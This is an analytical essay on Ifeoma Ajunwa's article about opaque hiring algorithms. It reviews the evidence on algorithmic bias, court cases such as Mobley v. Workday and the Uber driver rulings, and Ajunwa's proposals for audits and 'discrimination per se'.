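# Ifeoma Ajunwa's "The Black Box at Work" and the opacity of workplace algorithms

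## What Ajunwa argues about secrecy in workplace algorithms

"The Black Box at Work" is a 2020 article by the law professor Ifeoma Ajunwa about the software that employers use to choose, watch and judge workers. A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose inner workings are hidden. In the systems Ajunwa describes, workers have to reveal a great deal about themselves but learn very little about how the software reaches decisions about them.

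The article belongs to the study of algorithmic management, the use of software to do managers' work, such as hiring, scheduling, rating and dismissing. Arora and Calegari (2026) write in *Inside the Black Box*, a report for the German foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, that algorithms are "quietly becoming the new managers of modern work". Most of Ajunwa's evidence is about hiring.

Ajunwa was teaching employment law at Cornell when the article came out, and moved to Emory University in 2023. Her interest in hiring software began with her doctoral research on people leaving prison. In *What's the answer when workplace surveillance creeps into the home?*, an episode of the podcast Reimagining the Internet, she recalls that they kept telling her they hated computers. She first thought they lacked computer skills, but she says the reason was that shops and fast-food restaurants would no longer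 give them a form or let them talk to a manager, and sent them to a website instead. There, by her account, a ticked box about a conviction or a gap in employment could end the application before any person read it. The applicants heard nothing back and had no way to check this explanation.

The article appeared in *Big Data & Society*, in a theme issue on Frank Pasquale's 2015 book *The Black Box Society*, a study of the secret algorithms behind finance, search and reputation. Transparency was the book's basic value, but five years later Pasquale was less sure of it. In *Revisiting the Black Box Society*, which announced the issue, Brevini and Pasquale (2020) ask whether transparency is a first step towards better uses of algorithms, is a demand that is easy to deflect, or makes matters worse by rationalising algorithmic control.

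In the abstract of "The Black Box at Work," Ajunwa argues that workers must hand over more and more personal data to get and keep a job, while the systems that collect it make employers' decisions harder for workers to see. That opacity can hide disparities in who gets hired. It can also help an employer conceal deliberate discrimination, which Ajunwa calls data-laundering. As data collection expands beyond its original purpose, workers lose autonomy. Ajunwa concludes that the black box at work denies workers justice in the sense of the philosopher John Rawls. Most of the support for these claims is in Ajunwa's longer works.

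### What employers see and what applicants see

The claim about lopsided disclosure has the most direct evidence behind it. Ajunwa and Greene (2019), in *Platforms at Work*, studied how employers came to adopt automated hiring platforms, drawing on 135 texts from the trade press, the popular press and corporate archives. They read the texts for the assumptions in their wording (critical discourse analysis) and asked what each design let managers and applicants do (affordance critique). The abstract of *Platforms at Work* lists five things that the platforms offer to management:

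- structured data fields that move easily around an organisation
- a clearer view of what people do inside and outside the workplace
- an information advantage over labour
- an "ecosystem" design that supports small applications for particular tasks
- management techniques that are the same from one workplace to the next

An excerpt published by the University of Maryland's information school (UMD iSchool, 2019) describes a job application to the department store Target. Applicants spent hours entering their work history and availability, agreeing to background checks, and taking personality and skills tests. They had 32 characters to describe each past job. The credit-reporting company Equifax had designed the system, which sorted applicants by Target's criteria. Anyone who objected to the terms had to give up on the job.

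Ajunwa's *The Paradox of Automation as Anti-Bias Intervention* (2020), in the *Cardozo Law Review*, gives further details of her work with Greene. The texts in that work trace the development of hiring platforms from 1990 to 2006. One vendor, Unicru, told users in its manuals to "clone your best people", which would tend to reproduce a firm's existing mix of workers. Ajunwa and Greene also surveyed the top twenty private employers in the Fortune 500, mostly retailers, and found that applicants for retail jobs had to apply online, where automated platforms sorted them first.

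Archives like these are good evidence of what vendors promised and what their designs allowed. They contain no rejection rates, and they cannot show whether a manager reviewing paper applications would have chosen differently. They also stop in 2006, long before employers began using language models. The survey shows that some very large employers offered no other way to apply, but it provides little information about small ones.

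A newer experiment shows the same imbalance and a reason employers accept it. In *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) studied interviews that an AI system conducts at the start of hiring. When recruiters saw the system's report as well as the résumé, 46 percent of the candidates they shortlisted passed a later human interview, compared with 29 percent when recruiters chose without the report. The hiring managers did not know which group each candidate came from. But the AI interview took 30 to 40 minutes, and about three quarters of the people invited never completed it. The vendor, micro1, keeps its prompts and scoring procedures proprietary. The researchers state that they had no access to the system's internals, although two of the four work with micro1, so an ordinary applicant is unlikely to get access.

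US law can protect a software maker's scoring method as a trade secret if the method is commercially valuable and the maker keeps it confidential. Ajunwa adds that the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 creates liability for reverse-engineering a copyrighted system, which deters outside researchers from trying.

### How biased results come to look neutral

The *Cardozo* article describes several ways data can make a bad decision seem authoritative. One is "data objectivity," the belief that numbers need no interpretation. Ajunwa disputes this by citing Kate Crawford, who points out that people design data sets and that some groups are under-represented in them. She also cites the legal scholar Anupam Chander, who argues that an algorithm trained on a record of discrimination may well repeat it.

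Amazon's abandoned hiring system is the standard example. Reuters reported in October 2018 that engineers in Edinburgh had built 500 computer models, which combed past candidates' résumés for some 50,000 key terms and searched the web for people to recommend. Most of the résumés came from men. The system marked down résumés containing the word "women's" and filtered out graduates of two women-only colleges. The engineers noticed within a year, and Amazon dropped the system without telling the public. Ajunwa remarks in a footnote that the software had at least put the disparity into concrete numbers, which discrimination law could in principle address. Managers who quietly sideline women leave no such figures. Automation can therefore expose bias as well as hide it, depending largely on who can see the output.

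Ajunwa uses the phrase "data as oracle" for accepting an algorithm's answer without asking what it means. She imagines a company that trains a system on the résumés of its ten best performers, all of them men who list rock climbing as a hobby. The system infers that good workers are male rock climbers. Such patterns can easily arise by chance. If a system checks for 1,000 unrelated traits, each of which half of all people have, the chance that all ten performers have a given trait is one half to the tenth power, or 1 in 1,024. On average, all ten will share about one of the 1,000 traits by luck alone.

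Ajunwa also describes a real case from Mark Girouard, an employment lawyer whose client was vetting a résumé-screening tool. An audit showed that the algorithm rated being named Jared and having played lacrosse in high school as the two factors most indicative of job performance. Although the correlation might have been statistically significant, the client could not easily argue that either factor mattered to the work, and decided against the tool.

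Nobody in this story set out to discriminate, but the tool could still have favoured men and applicants from white, well-off families without holding any data on race, sex or income. Jared is a man's name, and high school lacrosse in the United States is associated with such families. The story can't show how often this happens, because it is one lawyer's account to a news site, with no named vendor and no figures. The secrecy was also only partial, since the employer did get to see how the tool worked, although a rejected applicant with a different name would never have learned that there was anything to ask about.

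Data-laundering, unlike the Jared case, involves intent. US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination against a member of a protected group, from disparate impact, which is a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. Data-laundering means using data to make disparate treatment look like a statistical accident. Ajunwa builds on the legal scholar Andrew Selbst and the computing researcher Solon Barocas, who showed how many choices go into a predictive system. An employer can decide what counts as a good worker, knowingly train the system on incomplete data, or select attributes that stand in for race or sex, and can give an innocent explanation for each choice. For instance, a rule against gaps in employment would disadvantage women who had left work to care for children or parents.

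The mechanism is plausible, but in her discussion of data-laundering Ajunwa names no employer who has done it, and neither Amazon nor the Jared tool is an example. Here she is warning about what opacity permits. The lack of cases is weak evidence either way, because successful laundering would leave few traces.

### Whether people would do better

Alex Miller, in a 2018 *Harvard Business Review* article, complained that critics of algorithms rarely ask how good decisions would be without them. Miller cited studies of hiring, credit, criminal justice and other fields in which algorithms were more accurate and less biased than the people they replaced. In one, a job-screening algorithm favoured "nontraditional" candidates more than human screeners did. Aka and colleagues report a similar result from the economist Bo Cowgill's 2020 study of a résumé screener. Miller grants that programmers trained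 these systems on biased data, but maintains that people are more biased. The legal scholar Stephanie Bornstein similarly argues that algorithms, if employers handle them properly, can suppress the stereotypes that affect human decisions.

Ajunwa calls the choice between human and automated decisions a false binary, because people set the parameters and pick the data for every automated decision. She leaves it to social science to determine whether platforms are less biased than managers, which would require long-term studies in several industries with adequate controls. She thinks the law need not wait for the answer. She also argues that a biased system can affect far more people than one prejudiced manager, because it can sort thousands of résumés or keep a job advertisement from millions of people.

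The false-binary point is correct, but it does not refute Miller. Employers still have to choose between people alone, software alone and some mixture, and researchers can compare the results. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, compared them using 27 months of data on 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. They divided a woman's chance of selection by a man's, so 1 means parity. The ratio was 0.699 for the software's top recommendations, 0.813 when recruiters ignored the recommendations and searched by hand, and 0.854 when recruiters looked at the recommendations before searching.

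This goes against Miller's general claim and fits Ajunwa's picture of people and software as one system. But recruiters decided when to consult the software, often according to how hard the vacancy looked, so the two sets of jobs differ. The measure also compares women and men across the whole CV database, whatever their qualifications for the job. The gap between software and people persists within the jobs where recruiters checked the list (0.710 for the software's top picks, 0.854 for the candidates recruiters contacted), and that comparison is harder to dismiss.

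The results for language models are different again. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested 29 models on invented candidates in 177 occupations and compared the results with earlier experiments in which researchers sent matched applications to real employers.

| Candidates | Human employers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
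| Black, compared with white | 32% fewer positive responses | 9% more |
| Disabled, compared with non-disabled | 41% fewer | 6% fewer |
| Female, compared with male | 4% more | 13% more |

The models came closer to equal treatment than the employers did on race and disability, but were further from it on sex. "Less biased" is a poor summary because a preference for Black or female candidates is still a decision based on race or sex. The profiles also stated each candidate's demographics outright, which real résumés seldom do. The effects came mainly from the later stage of training, in which developers adapt a model to human norms. Wang and colleagues could look for a cause in the training data only with Olmo 3, because no other model family in their sample has fully open training data.

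The best evidence on scale and concealment comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which uses about 4.2 million real applications to 156 employers. A single vendor, pymetrics, screened all the applicants through online games. US regulators look for a group whose selection rate is less than four fifths of the most favoured group's, by a statistically significant margin. Pymetrics met this standard over the whole data set, recommending 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But when jobs were tested separately, about 11 percent failed the standard for Black applicants, and those jobs drew about 26 percent of Black applicants' applications. Overall figures can look fair even when those for individual jobs do not, as might happen if a vendor recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses.

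Bommasani and colleagues also found that 4 percent of people who applied for ten positions were rejected for all of them, more than independent decisions would produce. In an earlier experiment, which sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms with varied screening methods, rejections followed the pattern of independent decisions. This contrast supports Ajunwa's worry about scale, but it does not show that human screeners would have treated the same applicants better. A failed four-fifths test also does not by itself make an employer's conduct illegal. The Bommasani study, with four years of data from eleven industries, is close to the research Ajunwa asked for in 2020, but it does not compare the tools with human screeners. For now the answer seems to depend on the tool and the group of applicants, which is roughly why Ajunwa declined to give one.

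### Autonomy and Rawls

There is also evidence that companies keep data after it has served its original purpose. Pymetrics kept an applicant's game results and used them again for any application to another of its clients within 330 days. Ajunwa told Hendrix (2023), in *Ifeoma Ajunwa on the Quantified Worker*, that automated video interviews collect face and voice prints, and that many candidates she met did not know software would grade them. After hiring, productivity platforms collect keystrokes and biometric data, according to an article from the American Civil Liberties Union.

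Whether this deprives workers of autonomy is only partly a factual question. Ajunwa says research finds that closely watched workers are less creative and sometimes less productive, which further studies could confirm or refute. Her objection would still apply if those studies found the opposite, because she holds that employers who reduce people to data points stop seeing them as full persons.

Ajunwa's appeal to Rawls is entirely a moral argument. Rawls held in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that fair principles for a society are those people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position in it. He argued that they would protect themselves against ending up at the bottom, and would accept inequalities only if these improved the position of the worst off.

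Rawls's test appeals to Ajunwa because someone who might turn out to be either the employer or the rejected applicant would hesitate to approve a system in which only the employer can learn the reasons for a rejection. But the test also considers how the worst off fare. If an opaque tool got more disadvantaged people into work than managers did, a person behind the veil might well accept the opacity. The comparison with human bias, which Ajunwa sets aside for legal purposes, therefore matters to her philosophical argument. Rawls's requirement that the principles of a just society be public supports her better, since secrecy can violate it regardless of who gets hired. However, Rawls was writing about a society's main institutions, and one company's hiring software is not obviously among them. Ajunwa's case is strongest where the largest employers all screen applicants this way and job seekers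 cannot avoid them.

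## What court cases show about secrecy and the power to contest decisions

A job seeker who cannot avoid an automated system can sue over it, but Ajunwa (2021) argues in *An Auditing Imperative for Automated Hiring Systems* that this remedy is weak because the employer or software vendor holds nearly all the evidence.

### The problem of proof

To win a disparate impact claim, an applicant has to show that a particular hiring practice caused a difference between groups. To do that, the applicant needs to know who else applied, how the software scored them and which groups they belonged to, and a rejection email doesn't include that information.

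Ajunwa relies here on two legal scholars. Sandra Sperino pointed out in 2005 that a statistical claim costs more to start than a claim of intentional discrimination, and that defendants hold most of the data and are slow to hand it over. Michael Selmi analysed court decisions in 2006 and found that disparate impact claims had rarely succeeded except against written tests. His finding may be less discouraging for challenges to automated hiring than it sounds, since a scored online assessment closely resembles a written test.

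Hiring systems may not record some of the evidence that applicants would need to contest a decision. Ajunwa describes a mother applying for a shop job who enters her availability as 9 a.m. to 3 p.m. and gets an error message each time she tries to continue. A 53-year-old man can't enter his graduation year because the form's menu goes back only to 2000. Both give up. If the system keeps no record of their attempts, a later count of rejected applicants will miss them.

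Ajunwa describes two cases that failed for lack of evidence. In one, *Gladden v. Bolden* (D.D.C. 2011), Warren Gladden, a Black man representing himself, accused NASA of race and age discrimination after its résumé software, Resumix, did not advance him despite what he called extensive experience. NASA testified that Resumix took no account of race, gender or age, and the court dismissed the case for lack of evidence. That testimony addresses whether the software used race or age as an input, but not whether Black or older applicants scored lower for some other reason, as they might if a tool rewarded playing lacrosse. Gladden would have needed other applicants' scores to find out.

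In the second case, Vazirabadi v. Denver Health, Alireza Vazirabadi applied for two jobs at a Denver hospital in 2016. He had ticked a box saying he was over 40 and had listed Farsi as a language. The hospital hired people aged 34 and 28, and he alleged discrimination by age and national origin. In 2018 the trial court found that he was relying "solely on conjecture" and ruled for the hospital without a trial.

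The Tenth Circuit's appeal ruling in *Vazirabadi v. Denver Health and Hospital Authority* (2019) makes the case a weaker example than Ajunwa's summary suggests, because people rather than software turned Vazirabadi down. An online test run by the vendor SHL put him in the 25th percentile and marked him "not recommended". A hospital employee still picked him for a telephone interview, along with 15 others out of 112 applications. A panel of employees then scored the interviews, and he did not make the last round.

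Vazirabadi had difficulty showing what the hospital knew. SHL sent it answers about age only in batches covering many applicants, and the one official with access had not looked at them in the relevant period. Vazirabadi believed that hidden data in his score report had revealed his age, but his evidence was a screenshot whose origin the judges could not establish. He had tried to hire a computer forensics firm, which declined because it was already working for the defence. Like Gladden, he had no lawyer. The case is decent evidence that an individual can hardly trace data between a vendor and an employer, but it does little to show that SHL's data revealed his age to the hospital.

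### Trade secrets and computer-access law

Ajunwa names two further legal obstacles. Vendors can claim their algorithms are trade secrets, and can invoke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the 1986 federal law against hacking.

Ajunwa notes that many employers do not know how their own AI tools work, because companies such as the video-interview vendor HireVue keep their methods as trade secrets to protect their market share. These employers cannot explain a rejection even if they want to. Trade secrecy gives weaker protection in a lawsuit, since a judge can order a company to show confidential material to the other side's experts and forbid them to pass it on, but the plaintiff's case has to reach that stage first.

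Vendors have reasons for confidentiality. A scoring method may be a small software company's main asset, and a competitor could copy it. Applicants could also game a published method, and Ajunwa mentions websites that already sell or share "answer keys" to employers' personality tests. The data that would best reveal bias consists of other applicants' personal details, which they did not submit for use in a stranger's lawsuit. These reasons justify limiting who sees the material, but they are weaker grounds for telling the applicant nothing, since a vendor can usually name the main reasons for a low score without revealing its code. In proposing an outside auditor bound to secrecy, Ajunwa accepts much of the vendors' case.

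The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to "exceed authorized access", and it also allows civil suits. Someone who tests a job site with invented applicants usually breaks its terms of service. When Ajunwa wrote, federal appeals courts disagreed over whether breaking those terms could violate the CFAA, and she treated the question as open.

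In June 2021, a few months after Ajunwa's article appeared, the Supreme Court settled much of the question of when someone exceeds their authorised access to a computer. In Van Buren v. United States, a police sergeant in Georgia had taken money to look up a number plate in a police database that he was entitled to use, though not for that purpose. The court held by six votes to three that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because the phrase covers people who obtain information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not people who misuse information they are allowed to see. The majority objected that the government's reading would make criminals of people who broke ordinary computer-use policies.

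So a researcher who opens an account that any member of the public could open now faces a much smaller risk under the CFAA. A federal judge had already reached a similar result in 2020, in an American Civil Liberties Union suit on behalf of academics who wanted to test job sites with fictitious profiles. But the Supreme Court did not decide whether a contract alone can put an area off limits or whether that takes a technical barrier such as a password. A website can also still close a tester's account or sue for breach of contract. The second obstacle in Ajunwa's article is therefore lower now, at least for outside testing. A rejected applicant needs the employer's records rather than an experiment, so this obstacle was never the applicant's main problem.

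### Challenges to secret scores and automated dismissals

Reported cases are a skewed sample of workers' grievances because most people who lose out never sue, and many disputes end in settlement or private arbitration. According to experts cited in a Reuters article, Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), there are few suits over hiring software because many applicants do not know when an employer uses AI and the cases are complicated to bring. The workers who have challenged secrecy most successfully already had the job, knew that software was judging them, and had a union's support.

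The Houston school district rated teachers with scores from EVAAS, a program that estimates how much each teacher raises pupils' test results, and used the scores in decisions about dismissal. The program's maker, SAS, kept the equations and source code secret from both the teachers and the district. The district did not check the scores itself, and it could not easily correct a mistake in one teacher's score because a new calculation could change everyone else's.

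The teachers' union sued, and in May 2017 a federal court let its procedural due process claim go to trial. Procedural due process is the constitutional rule that government must give people a fair chance to contest a decision before taking away something they have a right to, such as a protected job. The court accepted that teachers might have no meaningful way to check their scores. It rejected the union's other constitutional claims, including the argument that the scores were too irrational to use at all.

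The court did not order SAS to reveal anything. It reasoned that if a public employer's secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to stop the policy and leave the trade secret alone. The district settled in October 2017 and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify. The case is the clearest American support for Ajunwa's view that secrecy is itself an injustice, because the teachers did not have to show that any score was biased or even wrong. But constitutional due process binds only government bodies, so an applicant rejected by a private employer such as Target could not use it.

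The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to private companies and gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this right in three cases that drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola.

Uber had deactivated some drivers' accounts for alleged fraud without properly explaining why, and had withheld details of how it set fares and allocated rides. Ola had withheld information about the fraud-probability scores and earnings profiles it compiled on drivers. Uber argued that its staff reviewed the deactivations, but the court found that their role was little more than symbolic, so the decisions counted as automated. The court also held that trade secrecy could not justify withholding the information, given what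 was at stake for the drivers. It ordered both companies to explain the reasoning behind the automated decisions it had identified.

A company may not comply when a court orders it to explain a decision. Later in 2023, another Amsterdam court found that Uber had still not complied in the cases of two deactivated drivers, and put the penalties at €584,000. Critics of data rights argue that even a full explanation would leave a company's power over its workers intact.

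The EU's Court of Justice addressed the conflict with trade secrets in February 2025, in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check, and the company that ran the check would not adequately explain how it had reached the result. The court ruled that the same provision of the GDPR entitled the customer to an intelligible explanation of how the company had actually used her data. The company could not meet this requirement just by giving her an algorithm or formula, but it might meet it by telling her how far different data about her would have changed the result.

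A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot give trade secrets automatic priority. The case was about credit, but the same provision applies when software alone rejects a job application.

That condition means this particular right would probably not have helped Vazirabadi even in Europe, since Denver Health's staff interviewed him and chose other people. Under the European rulings, a person can ask for reasons before having any evidence of discrimination, whereas an American applicant generally needs some evidence before a court will make the employer answer.

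### Mobley v. Workday

The largest American test case is still under way. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through software from Workday, a California company, and got none of them. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the court dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 because it contained too few facts, but let him file another.

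Mobley's second complaint did better, using evidence that any applicant might have. He pointed to the number and range of his rejections, and to emails sent outside business hours, including one within an hour of his application. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin found it plausible that Workday's software was rejecting him automatically based on something other than his qualifications. She allowed the disparate impact claims to continue and dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. An outsider can therefore start a case without knowing how the software works, though few applicants have 100 rejections to use as evidence.

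Mobley has not proved discrimination. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether the alleged conduct would be illegal. The court's decision in May 2025 to let other applicants over 40 join the age claim does not prove discrimination either, because Mobley had to meet only what Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) calls a "low bar". Workday says that its tools look only at qualifications and do not make hiring decisions.

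On 22 June 2026 Judge Lin ruled on another motion to dismiss (Maatman, Brown and Underwood of the law firm Duane Morris, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). The judge allowed claims under California's anti-discrimination law, even for applicants living elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the software from its California headquarters. The judge also allowed a claim that the tools can screen out people with disabilities by picking up signs such as medical leave. The judge dismissed a new claim of bias against Asian Americans and struck out a theory that Workday was itself liable as an employer, because the plaintiffs had not had permission to add either.

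According to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the judge refused on 6 July to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. Workday has since answered a fourth amended complaint, denying all liability. As of August 2026, no court had decided whether Workday's software discriminates.

The dispute over evidence bears more directly on Ajunwa's argument. The plaintiffs requested the results of Workday's bias tests on its software and data on people who had applied for jobs with its customers. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied both requests on 29 May 2026, the same lawyers report (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*).

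Neither refusal was based on trade secrecy. Beeler held that attorney-client privilege, which keeps communications between lawyers and clients confidential, covered the bias tests, including their code and results, because Workday's lawyers had chosen the data and used the results to give legal advice. Favro, in *AI Governance*, notes that Beeler thought the test data was relevant to the plaintiffs' case, even if it was not the best evidence for it. Judge Lin upheld the ruling on 24 June.

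The plaintiffs could not get the applicant data from Workday because, under its contracts, the data belongs to its customers and Workday has no right to demand it from them. They had also subpoenaed third parties for data, and some replied that the plaintiffs should ask Workday. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) warns employers that they may have to produce such data themselves, so the evidence is not necessarily lost. But collecting it from each customer is much harder than getting it from a single vendor.

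Beeler did order Workday to hand over the diversity reports it had filed with the government, because Workday uses the same tools to hire its own staff. The reports may show what Workday knew about disparities, but they are a poor substitute for the customers' data because the standard federal form counts a company's employees and leaves out the applicants it rejected.

Proof can be missing because lawyers fail to pursue it, as well as because companies keep it secret. In January 2026 the judge in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2026), in the Northern District of California, criticised the plaintiffs' lawyers for appearing to have been "asleep at the wheel". Workday had given them a list of customers in October 2025, but by January they had not subpoenaed any third party. They also seemed to have left whole volumes of Workday's documents unopened for months. The judge called it an important case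 that might involve hundreds of millions of people, and asked whether the lawyers meant to commit the resources it needed.

The privilege ruling may matter beyond this case. A reasonable argument for it is that companies will look harder for bias if the results cannot be used against them. But Workday says publicly that it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups, and Beeler held that advertising the existence of the tests did not oblige it to share them. Workday would risk losing the privilege if it used the results to defend itself in court. Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a newsletter for defence lawyers, uses the ruling as a guide for future testing, with lawyers choosing the data from the start and this testing kept separate from any that a regulator requires.

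## The duties Ajunwa proposes for employers and software makers

Ajunwa wants employers to audit their hiring software and keep the records, and software makers to show applicants their files. In Mobley v. Workday, the plaintiffs could not see the company's bias tests because Workday's lawyers had directed the testing. Ajunwa's proposals would give companies less control over what they test and who sees the results. Most of these proposals would need a new statute, or a court willing to read an existing one broadly.

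### Audits and the records they need

The legal scholar Pauline Kim argued in 2017 that US law allows employers to audit their hiring software for bias. Ajunwa goes further and says the spirit of discrimination law requires these audits. She relies on a duty of care that several scholars find implied in Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against job discrimination. David Oppenheimer argued in 1993 that an employer can discriminate through negligence, by failing to prevent discrimination, much as it can be liable for an unsafe workplace. Richard Thompson Ford wants the law to define the employer's duty to avoid decisions that harm stigmatised groups. These are academic readings of the statute, and an employer does not break Title VII merely by never auditing its software.

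Ajunwa asks for a federal mandate that large employers regularly audit their own hiring results, as banks audit their accounts. She cites banking guidance that keeps internal auditors independent of daily operations. The audit would check whether the software's predictions are accurate and whether any protected group does worse. It might also identify rejected candidates who went on to excel at other companies.

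Hiring systems often lack the data for this. Ajunwa faults the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill introduced in the Senate in 2019, for not addressing record-keeping. She would require employers to use only systems that retain failed applications, including those applicants could not finish.

Auditors also need applicants' race, sex and age, but many forms make these questions optional. Paper applications used to come with a "tear-off sheet" for these details, which someone removed before the form reached the decision-maker. Ajunwa proposes an electronic version. Applicants would have to answer the questions, and the system would store the answers separately and lock them until the employer had decided. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, accepted the paper version in an informal letter in 2002.

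The proposal requires workers to hand over even more personal data, which is the first problem "The Black Box at Work" raises. Ajunwa would limit the harm by anonymising and aggregating the data, deleting it after a set time and penalising anyone who resold it. That might reassure an applicant who fears a biased recruiter, but probably not one who doubts that the vendor will delete anything. The order of the questions also matters, because the mother who gave up at the availability page would be counted as a woman only if the form had asked her sex earlier.

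### What the numbers can prove

Ajunwa calls testing for disparate impact "a relatively simple matter" once the records exist. She would use the federal four-fifths guideline, under which a ratio of selection rates below 0.8 fails the test.

In a hypothetical case, an employer's software screens 200 men and 100 women, and passes 60 of the men and 15 of the women. The pass rate is 30 percent for men and 15 percent for women, a ratio of 0.5. To meet the guideline's minimum ratio of 0.8, nine more women would have had to pass.

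With numbers this large, chance is an unlikely explanation. If the software were equally likely to pass men and women, a standard statistical test suggests that a gap this wide would appear about once in 200 tries. If only 12 of 40 men and 3 of 20 women had passed, the ratio of women's pass rate to men's would still be 0.5, but chance would produce a gap this wide about one time in five.

Even a gap too large for chance does not prove that the software treated similar people differently. Suppose the job calls for a forklift licence, which 100 of the men and 25 of the women hold, and the software rejects everyone without one. It has then passed 60 percent of the licensed applicants of each sex, and the licence accounts for the whole gap. The legal question is then whether the job needs the licence. An employer can defend a practice that disadvantages women by showing that it is job-related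 and a business necessity, but the applicant can still win by pointing to an alternative that would meet the same need. The ratio also can't show that anyone meant to exclude women, or which of the 85 rejected women would otherwise have got the job.

Poor records can make the result look better than it is. If another 60 women had given up at a faulty availability page, and no men had, the women's true rate would be 15/160, about 9 percent, and the ratio would fall to 0.31. An audit would miss these women without the records of incomplete applications that Ajunwa demands.

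The guideline is under political pressure. According to *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026), the Justice Department argued in a June 2026 memorandum that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact conflict with Title VII. Fourteen state attorneys general replied in September that disparate impact claims remain valid under state and federal law. If federal agencies stop treating the ratio as evidence, auditors can still calculate it, but employers would have less reason to act on it.

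### Who would check the auditors

Ajunwa cites Dipayan Ghosh, a former Facebook privacy official who has no confidence in companies that review themselves. She also wants outside audits, either by the EEOC, which would certify software before employers could use it, or by an independent body whose lawyers and data scientists would test it periodically. Employers that passed could display a "Fair Automated Hiring Mark" on their websites and job advertisements. Her models are LEED, the certificate for environmentally sound buildings, and a plan by the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jennifer Brown for a mark that employers could earn by promising not to discriminate based on sexual orientation.

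Either kind of auditor could end up serving the companies it checks. Ajunwa points out that government agencies are open to industry influence and to changes of administration. Her example is an Obama-era rule on collecting pay data, which the EEOC's acting chair halted in 2017 under President Trump. A private certifier earns money from the certificates it issues, so it has a reason to issue them freely. Ajunwa replies that the certifier also has a reputation to protect, that employers would come to it voluntarily, and that job applicants could expose an undeserved certification.

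These replies are weak. Ajunwa says elsewhere that outside audits should be compulsory, and employers that have to buy one will be tempted to look for a lenient auditor. Applicants cannot easily expose a bad certificate either, because, as she herself argues, they cannot see how the software judged them. A whistleblower inside the company, whom she also mentions, is a more realistic check.

Ajunwa's example of an inadequate audit involves HireVue, a video-interview company. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, complained to the Federal Trade Commission about HireVue's use of AI to assess candidates. HireVue later stopped scoring facial expressions, and in January 2021 it announced the results of an audit by O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing.

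The HireVue audit covered only ready-made assessments for people early in their careers. It left out the custom assessments that HireVue builds around a client's own measures of job performance, where an algorithm is most likely to copy a firm's past bias. The auditors acknowledged that their case was "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall". An audit with such a narrow scope can be accurate and still miss the main problem. Ajunwa also wanted figures on who had applied and how each group had fared. She still welcomed the audit, which identified accents and the length of answers as possible sources of bias that needed more work. She concludes that outside audits need common standards, and perhaps a government agency to carry them out.

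Ajunwa also expects audits to generate statistics that help applicants in court. The privilege ruling in the Workday case suggests that audits will do this only if the law requires them.

### Discrimination per se

In the *Cardozo* article, Ajunwa proposes "discrimination per se" as a third kind of claim under Title VII, alongside disparate treatment and disparate impact. If an employer failed to audit its hiring system and correct any bias, a court would treat that failure as initial evidence that the employer meant to discriminate. The employer would then have to prove that its practice was not discriminatory.

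Ajunwa's model is negligence per se, a rule in accident law under which breaking a safety statute counts as carelessness in itself. In Osborne v. McMasters, an 1889 Minnesota case, a drugstore clerk sold poison without the warning label that state law required, and the customer drank it and died. Breaking the labelling law was enough to establish negligence.

The clerk in Osborne had broken a statute, but no federal statute requires employers to audit their hiring software. Ajunwa acknowledges this gap and says the inference of intent would follow if the law came to require audits. She also offers a version that would not need a statute. An applicant would argue that a practice, such as using data that stands in for race, is so egregious that the employer should have to justify it. Courts would decide case by case what counts as egregious.

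Ajunwa discusses two objections. The first is that this standard is unclear. She answers that every new doctrine starts out unclear, and that courts already disagree about which statistics establish disparate impact. That is true, but an employer would want to know in advance what kind of audit is good enough. Case law could take many years to settle that question, and a statute could settle it sooner.

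The other objection is that this would burden employers. Ajunwa replies that employers adopt automated hiring to save money, and that checking software is no more of a burden than monitoring human recruiters for illegal conduct, which they already have to do. This argument is persuasive for a company with thousands of applicants, but less so for a small firm that buys a tool from a vendor and makes a few hires a year. The small firm would have to pay for an audit but would have too few applicants to learn much from it. Ajunwa limits her proposal for internal audits to large organisations, and the same limit would make sense here.

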